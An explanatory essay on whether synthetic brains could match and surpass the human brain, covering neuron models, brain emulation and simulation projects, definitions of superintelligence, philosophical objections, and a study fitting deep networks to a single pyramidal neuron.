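# Whether synthetic brains could match and then exceed the human brain: neuron modelling, network scaling and shared learning

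## What is claimed, and what counts as a synthetic brain

A synthetic brain is a non-living machine meant to do what a brain does. Some researchers try to make one by copying a real brain's cells and wiring into a computer. Many more train large artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, on text and other data, and mostly ignore how brains work. Some people in both groups expect machines to match the human brain and perhaps exceed it. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons finds it plausible that his readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably some decades from now. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think it unlikely that artificial intelligence would level off at or near the human level, at least where many AI systems work together.

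Both projects grew out of the work of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who in 1943 described the brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off and argued that a network of such devices could do simple calculations. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the historian Matthew Cobb calls this "complete rubbish" as an account of nervous systems. The idea was more successful as a basis for building machines, and the phrase "neural network" now refers to two very different things.

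### Neurons and artificial units

A neuron is a cell that receives signals on branches called dendrites and sends its own signal down a long fibre called the axon. Chemicals from other neurons reach the dendrites, where some make the cell more likely to fire and others make it less likely. If the combined effect is strong enough, the cell fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down the axon. At the far end, the spike releases chemicals that act on the next cells. The junction where this happens is called a synapse.

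Synapses vary in strength, and experience changes that strength. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that pathways in the brain grow stronger with use and weaker without it. If neuron A regularly helps to make neuron B fire, the synapse between them strengthens, and a smaller signal from A is later enough to make B fire. Much of what people call learning consists of a very large number of such changes.

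Real neurons do more than switch on and off. Quanta Magazine describes a single neuron in a maggot that signals when the body has stretched too far. It has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and it fires faster the more the maggot stretches, so its firing rate indicates how much the maggot has stretched. Brains also use neuromodulators, chemicals that spread widely and change how whole circuits respond over seconds or minutes.

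The usual figures for a human brain are 86 billion neurons and on the order of 100 trillion synapses, or more than a thousand synapses per neuron. About 16 billion of the neurons are in the cerebral cortex, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the 86 billion figure to four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71. A second team used the same method on five elderly women and got an average of about 67 billion. Goriely concludes that, with samples this small, the true average could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. This uncertainty hardly matters to arguments that depend on factors of ten or a thousand.

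An artificial neural network consists of units that are much simpler. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (the weights), adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function. For three inputs:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is an adjustable offset. Suppose the inputs are 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0, the weights are 0.8, −0.4 and 0.3, and the offset is −0.5. The total is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7. A common choice for f leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the output is 0.7. If the first input drops to zero, the total becomes −0.1 and the output is 0.

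Training means changing the weights until the outputs are right. If the correct output in the example was 1.0, the unit fell short by 0.3. The standard procedure adjusts each weight in proportion to the error and to the input it multiplies. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.83, −0.385 and 0.36 and the offset becomes −0.47. The same inputs now give about 0.89, which cuts the error by more than half. In practice, a change that reduces the error on one example can increase it on another, and training goes through many examples in small steps.

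In a network with many layers, it is hard to know which weights contributed to an error in the final output. Backpropagation calculates each weight's contribution by working backwards from the error, layer by layer. Paul Werbos developed the method, and a 1986 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues made it influential. Quanta Magazine notes that it did not come directly from neuroscience. For a large language model, the training example is a stretch of text and the correct output is whatever comes next. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them slightly after each wrong prediction. The weights (also called parameters) play roughly the part that synaptic strengths play in a brain. But the network's units have no chemistry and usually produce no spikes, and much of the dispute over synthetic brains is about whether these differences matter.

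### Emulations, simulations, chips and trained networks

People use "artificial brain" and similar phrases for at least four kinds of machine, and readers regularly mistake news about one for news about another.

An emulation is a model that behaves like a particular brain because it reproduces that brain's internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. There is no official list of what it must contain. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* sets a minimum: a verified wiring diagram of all the neurons (a connectome), detailed models of the individual neurons, a variety of cell types including some that are not neurons, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators, timing to the millisecond, and a virtual body. No existing model of any animal has all of these, and one that did might still be a bad copy. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons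 and colleagues, 2025) treats faithfulness as a separate property, which researchers have to measure by comparing the model's predictions with the living animal.

A brain-scale simulation is a run of a model network with about as many neurons as a brain. The best-known human-sized example comes from Fudan University in China, where researchers simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. Because nobody knows the wiring of a human brain, they extrapolated it from an MRI scan of one author's brain, at a resolution that Schons puts at a million times coarser than the width of a cell. The model ran at 1/120 of real speed, so simulating about five minutes of brain time took some ten hours. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a newer simulator, built for 100 trillion synapses. Simulations of this size are a real achievement in computing, but their size is no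 reason to think that the Fudan network has any of the scanned author's memories.

Brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, chips are hardware whose circuits imitate some feature of nervous tissue, often the exchange of spikes, usually to save energy. Someone must still load a network onto the chip, and that network could be a copy of a brain or a product of training. "Neuromorphic" can also refer to software that borrows from biology. Srikanth Ramaswamy's group at Newcastle University, for instance, reported in preliminary work that networks learned better when their artificial neurons fired at different rates.

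Nearly all the recent success of AI has come from trained artificial neural networks, which have become less like biological ones. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as surprisingly powerful and unlike the brain, with no internal dynamics and no ability to tell time. Schons compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without copying a bird's feathers or muscles.

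Synthetic brains are not a perfectly sharp category. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, treats copying the brain as a matter of degree, from a close emulation down to an AI that takes only a few key insights from brains and might be very unlike a person. Networks that recognise images are near the lower end because their layers follow a simplified account of the visual cortex. Some laboratories attach living neurons to electronic components, but the claim does not cover these devices because they are partly alive.

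An example from Zanichelli and colleagues shows the difference between copying a brain and training a network. A language model trained on someone's diary learns the statistical patterns of the text and can produce new entries in the writer's style, with the writer's opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent an answer, which may sound right. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory, because the researchers copied its physical trace, or report that there was none. Better training on the same diary would not remove this difference, because a diary contains far less information than is needed to determine which brain wrote it. Many different brains could have written the same pages.

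Zanichelli and colleagues call the diary model a simulation. They take their definition from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, in which a simulation matches a system's outputs but need not reproduce the causes behind them. Most neuroscientists use the word more broadly, for any computer run of a model brain, however much biology it contains. Zanichelli and colleagues also use this broader sense when they write about simulations of the worm or the fly. Schons calls language models "brain simulation models" in his guide but writes in his essay that they are not brain simulators. The term "brain-scale simulation" uses the broader, ordinary sense.

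These distinctions do not rank the machines by ability. The diary model is a poor copy of the diary's writer, but a language model that doesn't resemble any particular person can still write a better essay than most people. So a trained network could match the human brain in ability without being an emulation of one.

### What it would take to rival a brain

"Equal" needs some unpacking too, because a machine could equal a brain in three respects that need not go together.

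One way to judge whether a synthetic brain matches the human brain is to give a machine and some people the same tasks and compare their results, which are what most tests of AI measure.

Another is learning, which covers how much experience the machine needs to acquire a new skill and how reliably it keeps that skill. Today's networks typically need huge amounts of training data.

The last is energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly twice what an LED bulb uses, and a machine that needs far more power to do the same work has not matched it in this respect. The comparison is hard to set up because, as Leo Kozachkov, a neuroscientist at IBM Research, points out in Quanta Magazine, nobody has settled whether to count a brain's training as one lifetime or as the hundreds of millions of years of evolution before it. The same problem affects comparisons of learning, since a baby does not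 start from random weights.

A system can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. A pocket calculator beats everyone at long division and uses almost no power, but it never learns anything. A perfect emulation of a human brain that ran as slowly as the Fudan model would need no more lessons than the original to learn French. But it would take two hours to think what the original thinks in a minute, and it would draw far more than the brain's 20 watts.

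It also matters which humans the machine has to equal. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, which is a much lower standard than matching the best person at each task. They also warn that human performance changes, because people can do more with better tools and textbooks. In the extreme case, people could build a superintelligent machine and use it to pass any test. They therefore define AGI relative to the individual performance of people today.

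### What it would take to surpass one

Bostrom's book defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Superintelligence 5*, the notes from a reading group on the book, summarises the three forms he distinguishes.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would do a year of human thinking in under nine hours, and the outside world would seem almost motionless to it.

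A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It improves when it gains members or organises them better, and it does best on work that splits into parts. Bostrom does not count a large company as one, even though it outperforms any one employee on many tasks, because he requires performance well beyond that of any existing group.

A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, however long they take. The gap would be like that between humans and other animals, since no amount of extra time would let a dog follow a proof. Summaries of Bostrom differ on whether speed matters. According to *Superintelligence 5*, such a system need not be faster than people at the things people can do. Pablo and Leo, in the Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry *Quality superintelligence*, require it to be at least as fast as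 a typical human mind. A very slow machine that proved theorems beyond any mathematician would qualify only under the first definition.

Bostrom thinks that the three forms suit different tasks, but that any of them could eventually produce the others. Genewein and colleagues set a more specific bar for what they call artificial superintelligence. On virtually every kind of task, it should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it should take perhaps a tenth of the time or less. A machine could therefore outperform every individual human who ever lived and still not meet this bar.

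Under these definitions, a chess program surpasses people only in chess, where it beats the world champion and finds moves that no person would find. Bostrom calls this "domain-specific" superintelligence, which *AI as IA* (2025) explains as vastly exceeding people in one area while being unusable beyond it. Genewein and colleagues likewise rule out AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If surpassing the brain meant surpassing it at any single task, machines would have done so decades ago and the question would be largely settled.

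A system that excels at mathematics but cannot learn a new job over several months is a harder case, and a realistic one. Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. But Musser (2024), in *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*, wrote that language models lacked the capacity for open-ended learning once their training was over. A new employee in an accounts department learns over the first few months which suppliers send late invoices and whose figures need a second look. A system with fixed weights and no other lasting memory would not retain any of this from one day to the next.

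Judged by its results, this system equals or exceeds people in mathematics, a much broader field than chess, but it does not equal them in learning. Nor is it a superintelligence in Bostrom's general sense, because much of the work people do for a living depends on learning on the job. Engineers might retrain it every month on the department's records, but we would still need to know how many records the retraining takes and what the system forgets in the process, which are also questions about learning.

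### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the case for synthetic brains comes down to five premises.

1. Intelligence does not need living tissue.
2. Machines can have enough computing power to do what a human brain does.
3. Copying a brain, or training an artificial network, can organise that computing power into intelligence.
4. Digital machines have further advantages that brains lack. For example, people can copy them exactly and run them faster, and identical machines can pool what they learn.
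5. Machines that match and then exceed the human brain will arrive by some particular date.

The first three together support the conclusion that a machine could rival the brain. They concern results and learning, so a machine could satisfy all three while using far more than 20 watts. They also don't address consciousness. *AI as IA* points out that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves open whether the machine would have any experiences.

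Premises 2 and 3 depend on each other because the computing power needed depends on how the machine uses it. An emulation that tracks the voltage in every branch of every neuron needs much more than one that treats each neuron as a single point. The "or" in premise 3 means that one route is enough. If copying brains proved hopeless, the argument could still succeed through training, and vice versa. But evidence for one route does not carry over to the other. A language model that passes a medical exam does not bring anyone closer to a working copy of a brain, and a good model of a fly's feeding circuit is very weak evidence that larger language models will learn to do new jobs.

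Premise 4 claims that synthetic brains could surpass the human brain as well as rival it. Its items match Bostrom's forms fairly well, since faster hardware would give speed and copying would give a large collective. The match with quality is less clear, because a million copies of an ordinary mind might not be able to think anything that one could not. Someone can accept the first four premises and reject every date proposed under premise 5, and a failed forecast shows only that the forecaster got the timing wrong.

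## Whether intelligence needs living tissue

The usual argument for the first premise is that a brain is a physical system, and a computer can calculate what a physical system will do to whatever precision is needed. So a program could take the signals that reach a brain from the eyes, ears and body and calculate the commands the brain would send to the muscles. A machine running that program would behave as the person does, without living cells.

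The claim that a computer can calculate anything a physical system does is less secure than it sounds. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, calls it "bold" and is unconvinced. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can calculate certain well-defined mathematical functions. Seth's 2025 paper, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, extends this limit to functions that involve continuous quantities, randomness or chaos, in which a tiny difference at the start grows until two runs have little in common. Computers can imitate many such processes, but usually not exactly.

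For matching a person's abilities, though, an inexact imitation is probably good enough, because the premise only needs a program that behaves as the person might well have behaved. A simulated brain might soon make different choices from the original and still play chess equally well. Real brains likewise change. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) points out that the molecules in a brain change from moment to moment while its mechanisms go on doing the same job.

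### Replacing neurons one at a time

Several philosophers have illustrated the premise by imagining that a brain's neurons are gradually replaced, and David Chalmers gives the best-known version. Surgeons remove one neuron and put a silicon chip in its place. Tiny devices on the chip detect the electrical and chemical signals that the neuron used to receive, the chip computes how the neuron would have responded, and other devices release the right signals. The surgeons then replace a neighbouring neuron with a chip that can communicate digitally with the first, and continue until no neurons are left. Because every chip responds exactly as its neuron would have, the muscles get the same commands at every stage and an observer sees no change in behaviour.

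If the all-silicon patient has no experience, Chalmers argues, then experience either vanishes when some single neuron is replaced, which seems arbitrary, or fades along the way. If it fades, a patient halfway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe, could sit at a basketball game and talk about the bright red uniforms while experiencing only a faint pink. Joe would reason perfectly well but be wrong about nearly everything he feels.

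Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes experience would not fade. He also imagines a switch that flips part of a brain between its neurons and a silicon backup. If the backup produced blue experiences instead of red ones, the patient's experience would jump back and forth without the patient noticing. He says both stories are arguments about plausibility and fall short of proof.

The philosopher Ned Block objects that this begs the question, because anyone who thinks that experience depends on the material will expect it to change during the surgery. But the dispute is about consciousness. On whether silicon could match a person's abilities, the thought experiment is no evidence at all, because Chalmers assumes it at the start. He assumes that:

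- each chip has exactly the input and output behaviour of the neuron it replaces
- the surgeons also replace any other cells that matter, such as the glial cells that surround neurons
- the copy is detailed enough to fix everything the person is disposed to do.

Given all that, unchanged behaviour follows immediately. Chalmers acknowledges that if no chip could do a neuron's job, a silicon copy would be impossible and his principle would not apply to silicon. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, likewise notes that the principle is compatible with laws of nature under which only neurons, glia and the like can have the necessary organisation. The philosopher John Searle suggested that the patient might slowly become paralysed as the silicon went in. Chalmers rightly dismisses this as irrelevant to his principle, but whether it would happen matters for whether a synthetic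 brain could match human abilities.

Seth collects several reasons critics have given to doubt that the chips could work. The philosopher Rosa Cao points to nitric oxide, a signalling chemical that passes straight through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it at an infeasible number of places. Seth also cites Chintaluri and Vogels, who found that some spikes help protect the neuron from a build-up of damaging chemicals. A chip has no such chemicals to clear, but omitting those spikes would change the signals that the next neurons receive, and to reproduce the spikes the chip would have to model the neuron's metabolism.

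These examples show that an exact copy would be harder to build, but not how exact the copy has to be. Experiments could help to settle that. Researchers have developed measures of whether one level of a system is "closed", meaning that finer details don't improve predictions at that level. Engineers design computers to be closed in this way, so a programmer can ignore the voltages. Seth warns that brains may not have evolved like that. If the level of spikes turned out to be nearly closed, designers could leave most of the chemistry out of a chip.

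### A proof that AI can approximate the brain

*Artificial Intelligence without Restriction Surpassing Human Intelligence with Probability One* (Huang, Westover and colleagues, 2024) claims to settle mathematically whether intelligence needs living tissue. The journal Neurocomputing accepted the paper in November 2024. Its method resembles gradual replacement, except that a small artificial neural network replaces each neuron and each synapse.

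They start from a theorem that Kurt Hornik proved in 1991. Take any continuous function f whose inputs stay within fixed bounds, and any error δ greater than zero, however small. Then there is a network with one layer of L units such that

| f(x) − [β₁g(a₁·x + b₁) + … + β_L g(a_L·x + b_L)] | < δ

Each g(a·x + b) is one artificial unit with weights a and offset b, and each β scales one unit's output. The vertical bars denote the average error over all allowed inputs, so the network may be badly wrong on a few of them.

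Huang and colleagues then state five theorems:

1. For any neuron, some artificial network approximates its input–output function as closely as we like.
2. The same holds for any synapse.
3. If several functions are "piecewise continuous" and meet a further condition that the paper calls all-or-none smoothness, then feeding their outputs into another such function gives a function of the same kind.
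4. The brain and its regions are therefore functions of this kind.
5. Artificial networks can therefore approximate the brain, or any part of it, with any small error.

A piecewise continuous function has no jumps except at the borders between a finite number of regions. Huang and colleagues assume that neurons and synapses behave this way, based on how biological cells respond. They also assume that timing, delays and chance don't affect the argument, and leave them out of the notation. These simplifications are reasonable, but they are assumptions about biology that the mathematics can't establish.

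The proof of the third theorem also has a gap. It assumes that a small enough change in the input always makes only a small change in the output, which is true of continuous functions but not at a jump such as a firing threshold. Suppose a neuron fires when its total input reaches 1, and the true total is 1.0001. If small errors in the artificial components upstream reduce the total to 0.9999, the original neuron fires but its copy does not. The input error of 0.0002 has become an error of one whole spike, which may push other neurons across their own thresholds.

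One could repair this by treating the chance of firing as a steep but continuous curve. The theorem would then hold for any chain of fixed length, but the parts might have to be extremely precise. If each stage multiplied small errors by ten, twenty stages would multiply them by 10²⁰. Brains also contain loops, so the chain keeps getting longer while the brain runs. Huang and colleagues warn that small inaccuracies in conventional neuron models could lead to big differences at higher levels, and the same is true of their artificial components.

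Even with the repair, we would know only that a suitable network exists. Hornik's theorem puts no limit on L, the number of units. A crude way to approximate a function is to list its value for every combination of inputs. With ten inputs and ten possible levels for each, the list has ten billion entries. With a thousand inputs, a modest number for a neuron, it has 10¹⁰⁰⁰, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Real neurons are surely much easier to approximate than this, but we can learn how much easier only by studying them.

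Hornik's theorem also does not show how to find the right weights. Somebody would have to record what each type of neuron does under a wide range of conditions, train a network on the recordings, and know how the neurons connect. The theorem would equally guarantee that some network could predict next month's weather from today's, if the weather were a continuous function of bounded measurements, but that does not help forecasters build one.

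The "probability one" in the title does not appear in any of the five theorems. In mathematics, the phrase needs a defined random process. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, heads will come up at some point with probability one, because we know the chances on each toss. Huang and colleagues define no such process. They list six things that favour AI: better algorithms, wider sources of data, more computing power, new materials, large numbers of AI agents, and faster exchange of knowledge. From these they conclude that unrestricted AI "could" surpass human intelligence with probability one "in the end". This undated forecast goes beyond the theorems, since a network that approximates a brain would only equal it.

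### Objections about understanding and experience

The most famous objection to thinking machines is the Chinese Room, from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle had in mind a program that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrived burnt and he stormed out of the restaurant without paying, the program could answer that he had not eaten the hamburger. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

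Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. He uses the rules to match the symbols he receives with symbols to hand back, going only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the symbols coming in are stories and questions, or that the ones he hands back are answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

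The usual reply is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. I doubt this would persuade many defenders of the reply, since a single neuron doesn't understand Chinese either.

Others suggest that the program should simulate the firing of neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle then imagines the man opening and closing valves on a huge system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and asks where the understanding is. Chalmers starts with a brain and arrives at nearly the same case. He replaces the neurons with tiny people, then lets the people combine their jobs until one person is left, keeping a written record of each neuron's state. He argues that there would still be experience, but that we shouldn't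 expect it to belong to the person keeping the record.

The room performs perfectly whoever is right, because Searle stipulates that its answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. A company that used it to answer letters from Chinese customers would have no complaint. Searle also leaves open whether thinking needs living tissue. He says that a man-made machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and that whether some other chemistry could provide them is an empirical question.

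Searle also remarks that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, and asks why a simulation of understanding should understand anything. *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, makes the good reply that a simulated calculator really does add. Getting wet takes water, but a sum is correct whatever produced it, so the question is whether a given mental ability is more like getting wet or more like adding.

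Seth usefully distinguishes intelligence from consciousness. He takes intelligence to be about what a system does, so an accurate enough simulation of it may count as the real thing, just as a computer really does play chess. Consciousness is about whether being the system feels like anything. A simulation is guaranteed to be conscious only if computation is sufficient for consciousness, which he doubts.

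Seth's view is biological naturalism, the claim that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. On his account, the brain perceives by guessing what caused its sensory signals and correcting the guess when it is wrong. Some of these guesses are about the body and serve mainly to keep things like blood pressure within safe limits. He links emotions to this kind of regulation. Even single cells stay alive by constantly rebuilding their own parts, which computers don't do. Seth therefore thinks that what a brain does may be inseparable from the living material it is made of.

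Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Seth allows that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more lifelike. But a reader could fully accept biological naturalism and still expect an unconscious machine to do everything that people do, unless some abilities require consciousness. Seth thinks some might. If so, an unconscious machine would lack those abilities, and testers could detect this.

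### Objections about performance

The physicist Roger Penrose argued in 1989 that human mathematicians can do something no computer can. He began from a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent set of formal rules, F, that is rich enough for arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that in effect means "this sentence cannot be proved from F". Because F is consistent, G cannot be proved from F, and so G is true. Penrose argued that a mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, while a computer that works by F can never prove it. Since the same reasoning applies to any such F, he concluded that no program can reproduce what mathematicians do.

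The standard reply is that the reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, which a computer working by F can also prove. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must know that F is consistent. If F were the complete rules of her own thinking, spread over trillions of synapses, she could hardly check them for consistency, and mathematicians do sometimes believe false theorems. Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, but they can correct the ones they find without knowing whether any are left. I think the standard reply succeeds. The hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts mentioned earlier don't refute Penrose, whose argument is about what is possible in principle, but they make it harder to see what he thinks machines would be missing in practice.

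Penrose also needed a physical process in the brain that no computer can imitate. Conventional computers can simulate ordinary quantum systems, though often far too slowly to be useful, so he proposed a new kind of physics. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff located it in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the warm, wet brain would destroy the necessary quantum states far faster than neurons fire, but Hameroff and his colleagues disputed his assumptions. Even if Penrose were right, engineers might build a device that used the same physics. His argument counts against digital computers, but it does not show that such a device would have to be alive.

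Much the same applies to the view that intelligence needs a body. Searle denied that a camera and limbs would add to a computer's understanding, but they would add to its abilities, such as by letting it hammer a nail. The body can be a robot or a simulated body in a simulated world.

Metabolism is a more serious candidate. Seth suggests some forms of intelligence may depend on patterns of organisation found only in living things, which machines may never imitate well enough. He cites the biologist Michael Levin, who thinks living material makes possible kinds of competence that other materials do not. If this is true, machines could not match those abilities, and the first premise fails for them. Seth offers it only as a possibility. The argument would be much stronger with an example of a task that living things can do but accurate simulations consistently get wrong.

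He also discusses "mortal computation", an idea from Geoffrey Hinton and others. Ordinary software gives the same result on any suitable machine, but this requires keeping every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0, which takes energy. A brain uses so little energy that its computations, if it performs any, are probably tied to its particular cells. A digital computer could still imitate them approximately. It would use more power, but its results might be no worse.

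These points about chemistry matter more for copies of brains than for trained networks, which were never meant to reproduce a neuron's behaviour. A language model has no metabolism and can still write a competent essay, so essay writing evidently doesn't require living tissue. If some ability does depend on being alive, it should be among the things that trained networks still do badly, such as learning a job over several months. But an engineer would first want to rule out ordinary explanations for these weaknesses, such as weights that stay fixed after training.

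## How much a single neuron computes

A chip that replaced a neuron would have to give the same outputs for the same inputs, so the amount of computation it needs depends on how complicated the neuron's response is. Neuroscientists model that response at several levels of detail. The simplest models take a handful of arithmetic operations to simulate a millisecond of a cell's activity, and the most detailed take millions. The choice of model can therefore change an estimate of the brain's computing power by a factor of a million or more.

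### From a single sum to a branching cell

Time plays no part in the artificial units of a trained network, which give the same output for the same inputs whatever came before.

The leaky integrate-and-fire model adds time. It is the most familiar point neuron, a model that sums its inputs at a single point and spikes when the sum passes a threshold. Each incoming spike raises or lowers the cell's voltage, which then leaks back towards its resting level:

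τ dV/dt = −V + input

Here V is the voltage above rest and τ sets the speed of the leak. In steps of one millisecond, this becomes

V(next) = V(now) × e^(−1/τ) + w₁ + w₂ + …

where the w's are the strengths of the synapses at which spikes have just arrived. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, used a version in which τ is 20 milliseconds, an excitatory spike adds 5 millivolts and an inhibitory spike subtracts 5. The voltage then keeps about 95% of its value from one millisecond to the next. Suppose that the threshold is 15 millivolts and the cell starts at rest:

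- Millisecond 1: two excitatory spikes arrive, and V rises to 10.
- Millisecond 2: nothing arrives, and V leaks to 9.5.
- Millisecond 3: an excitatory and an inhibitory spike cancel out, and V leaks to 9.0.
- Millisecond 4: one excitatory spike arrives, and V rises to 13.6.
- Millisecond 5: another arrives, and V reaches 17.9. The cell spikes and V returns to 0.

If the last two spikes had come 40 milliseconds later, V would have peaked at about 10.9 and the cell would have stayed silent.

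This model requires little computation. In a 2004 comparison, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich counted about 5 operations per simulated millisecond. His own model, which adds a second variable for the cell's recovery after a spike, needs about 13. Zanichelli and colleagues note that tuning just four parameters can make it fire regularly, in bursts or in rapid chatter, but they warn that its behaviour can change with the size of the time step.

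In both of these models, the modeller simply decrees that a spike happens when the voltage gets high enough. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained in 1952 where the spike comes from, using the giant nerve fibre of the squid. A cell's membrane has channels that let particular charged atoms through, and many of these channels open and close with the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley added up the currents:

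C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge and I is the incoming current. The other terms are the sodium, potassium and general leak currents. Each g is the largest possible conductance for that current, and each E is the voltage at which the current stops. The variables m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and measure how far the channels' gates are open. Each has its own equation, such as dm/dt = α(V)(1 − m) − β(V)m, where α is the rate at which closed gates open and β is the rate at which open gates close.

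If h is 0.6 and m is 0.5, the sodium channels conduct 0.5³ × 0.6, or 7.5%, of their maximum. Sodium flows in and raises the voltage, which opens more gates. When m reaches 0.9, with h still at 0.6, the channels conduct 44% of their maximum. This runaway process produces the rising part of the spike. Then h falls, potassium flows out and the voltage drops again.

By Izhikevich's count, the Hodgkin–Huxley model takes about 1,200 operations per millisecond, partly because the gates move so fast that the program must take very short time steps. Such counts are rough. *Single-Entity Spiking Neuron Models* (2026), a survey, gives between 8 and 13 operations for three very simple models, but it treats raising a number to a power as one operation and warns that the numbers vary with how the program is written. *Spiking Neural Networks for Communication Systems* (2026) says the leaky integrate-and-fire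 model is popular because of its low complexity, which makes it less biologically plausible.

All of these models treat the cell as a single point, but most of a neuron's synapses are out on its dendrites. A compartmental model divides the dendrites into short segments and computes the voltage in each. For a segment in the middle of a branch,

C dV/dt = g(V_left − V) + g(V_right − V) + I_own

The first two terms are the currents from the neighbouring segments, and I_own is the current through the segment's own channels and synapses. If the segments have channels like those in the Hodgkin–Huxley model, the dendrites are "active" and can produce local spikes, which may or may not make the whole cell fire.

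The compartmental model that Beniaguev and colleagues studied has 639 segments, with 12 kinds of channel in each dendritic segment. At 1,200 operations per segment, simulating a millisecond would take about 770,000 operations. The extra channels and shorter time steps could easily raise this tenfold, so a reasonable guess for one cell is between one billion and ten billion operations per second. Tuning such models to recordings can also take hundreds of thousands of processor hours, according to *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026).

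### Fitting a network to a pyramidal cell

Beniaguev and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem asked how large an artificial network must be to imitate a single neuron. They chose a published model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch. Pyramidal cells have one tree of dendrites around the base of the cell body and another that rises towards the surface of the brain.

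The training data came from six-second simulations in which every segment of the cell had one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse, or 1,278 inputs in all. The input spikes were random, and their rates rose and fell irregularly. At the busiest moments, the input was equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses each receiving one spike a second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses each receiving four. The simulated cell fired about once a second on average.

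The artificial network received the same input spikes and had to predict, for every millisecond, the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell would spike. Beniaguev and colleagues used a temporal convolutional network, in which each unit takes input from a stretch of recent activity in the layer below and applies the same weights at every moment.

The team first tried the method on a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, and a network with a single hidden unit predicted it almost perfectly. The pyramidal cell was much harder to predict. Many ordinary networks failed, and the one that worked had seven layers of 128 units. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers and reports that the network also did well on inputs far outside its training data.

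The seven-layer network accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage. It predicted spikes with an AUC of 0.9911, where guessing would score 0.5. The AUC is the chance that the network gave a higher spike probability to a random millisecond in which the cell spiked than to a random millisecond in which it did not.

News reports describe this as 99% accuracy, which is misleading. The cell spiked in only about one millisecond in a thousand, so a network that never predicted a spike would be right 99.9% of the time. To turn probabilities into definite spikes, Beniaguev and colleagues accepted false alarms in 0.2% of the silent milliseconds, or about two a second, compared with one real spike a second. But they point out that this measure counts a prediction one millisecond early or late as a false alarm, even though it is nearly right.

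Most of the difficulty came from one kind of channel, the NMDA receptor. It opens fully only when a chemical signal has arrived and the voltage around it is already high. In the standard formula, with the steepness that Beniaguev and colleagues used, it conducts roughly 1% of its maximum at −70 millivolts and more than 10% at −40. Several spikes arriving close together on one branch can therefore have a much bigger effect than the same number scattered over the cell. The current also lasts tens of milliseconds, so spikes can reinforce each other without arriving at the same instant.

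As a control, they removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell and increased its input to keep it firing about once a second. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units then scored 0.9913, compared with 0.9769 for a network of the same size when the receptors were in place. The simplified cell was still more complex than a point neuron, because a single hidden unit could not match it.

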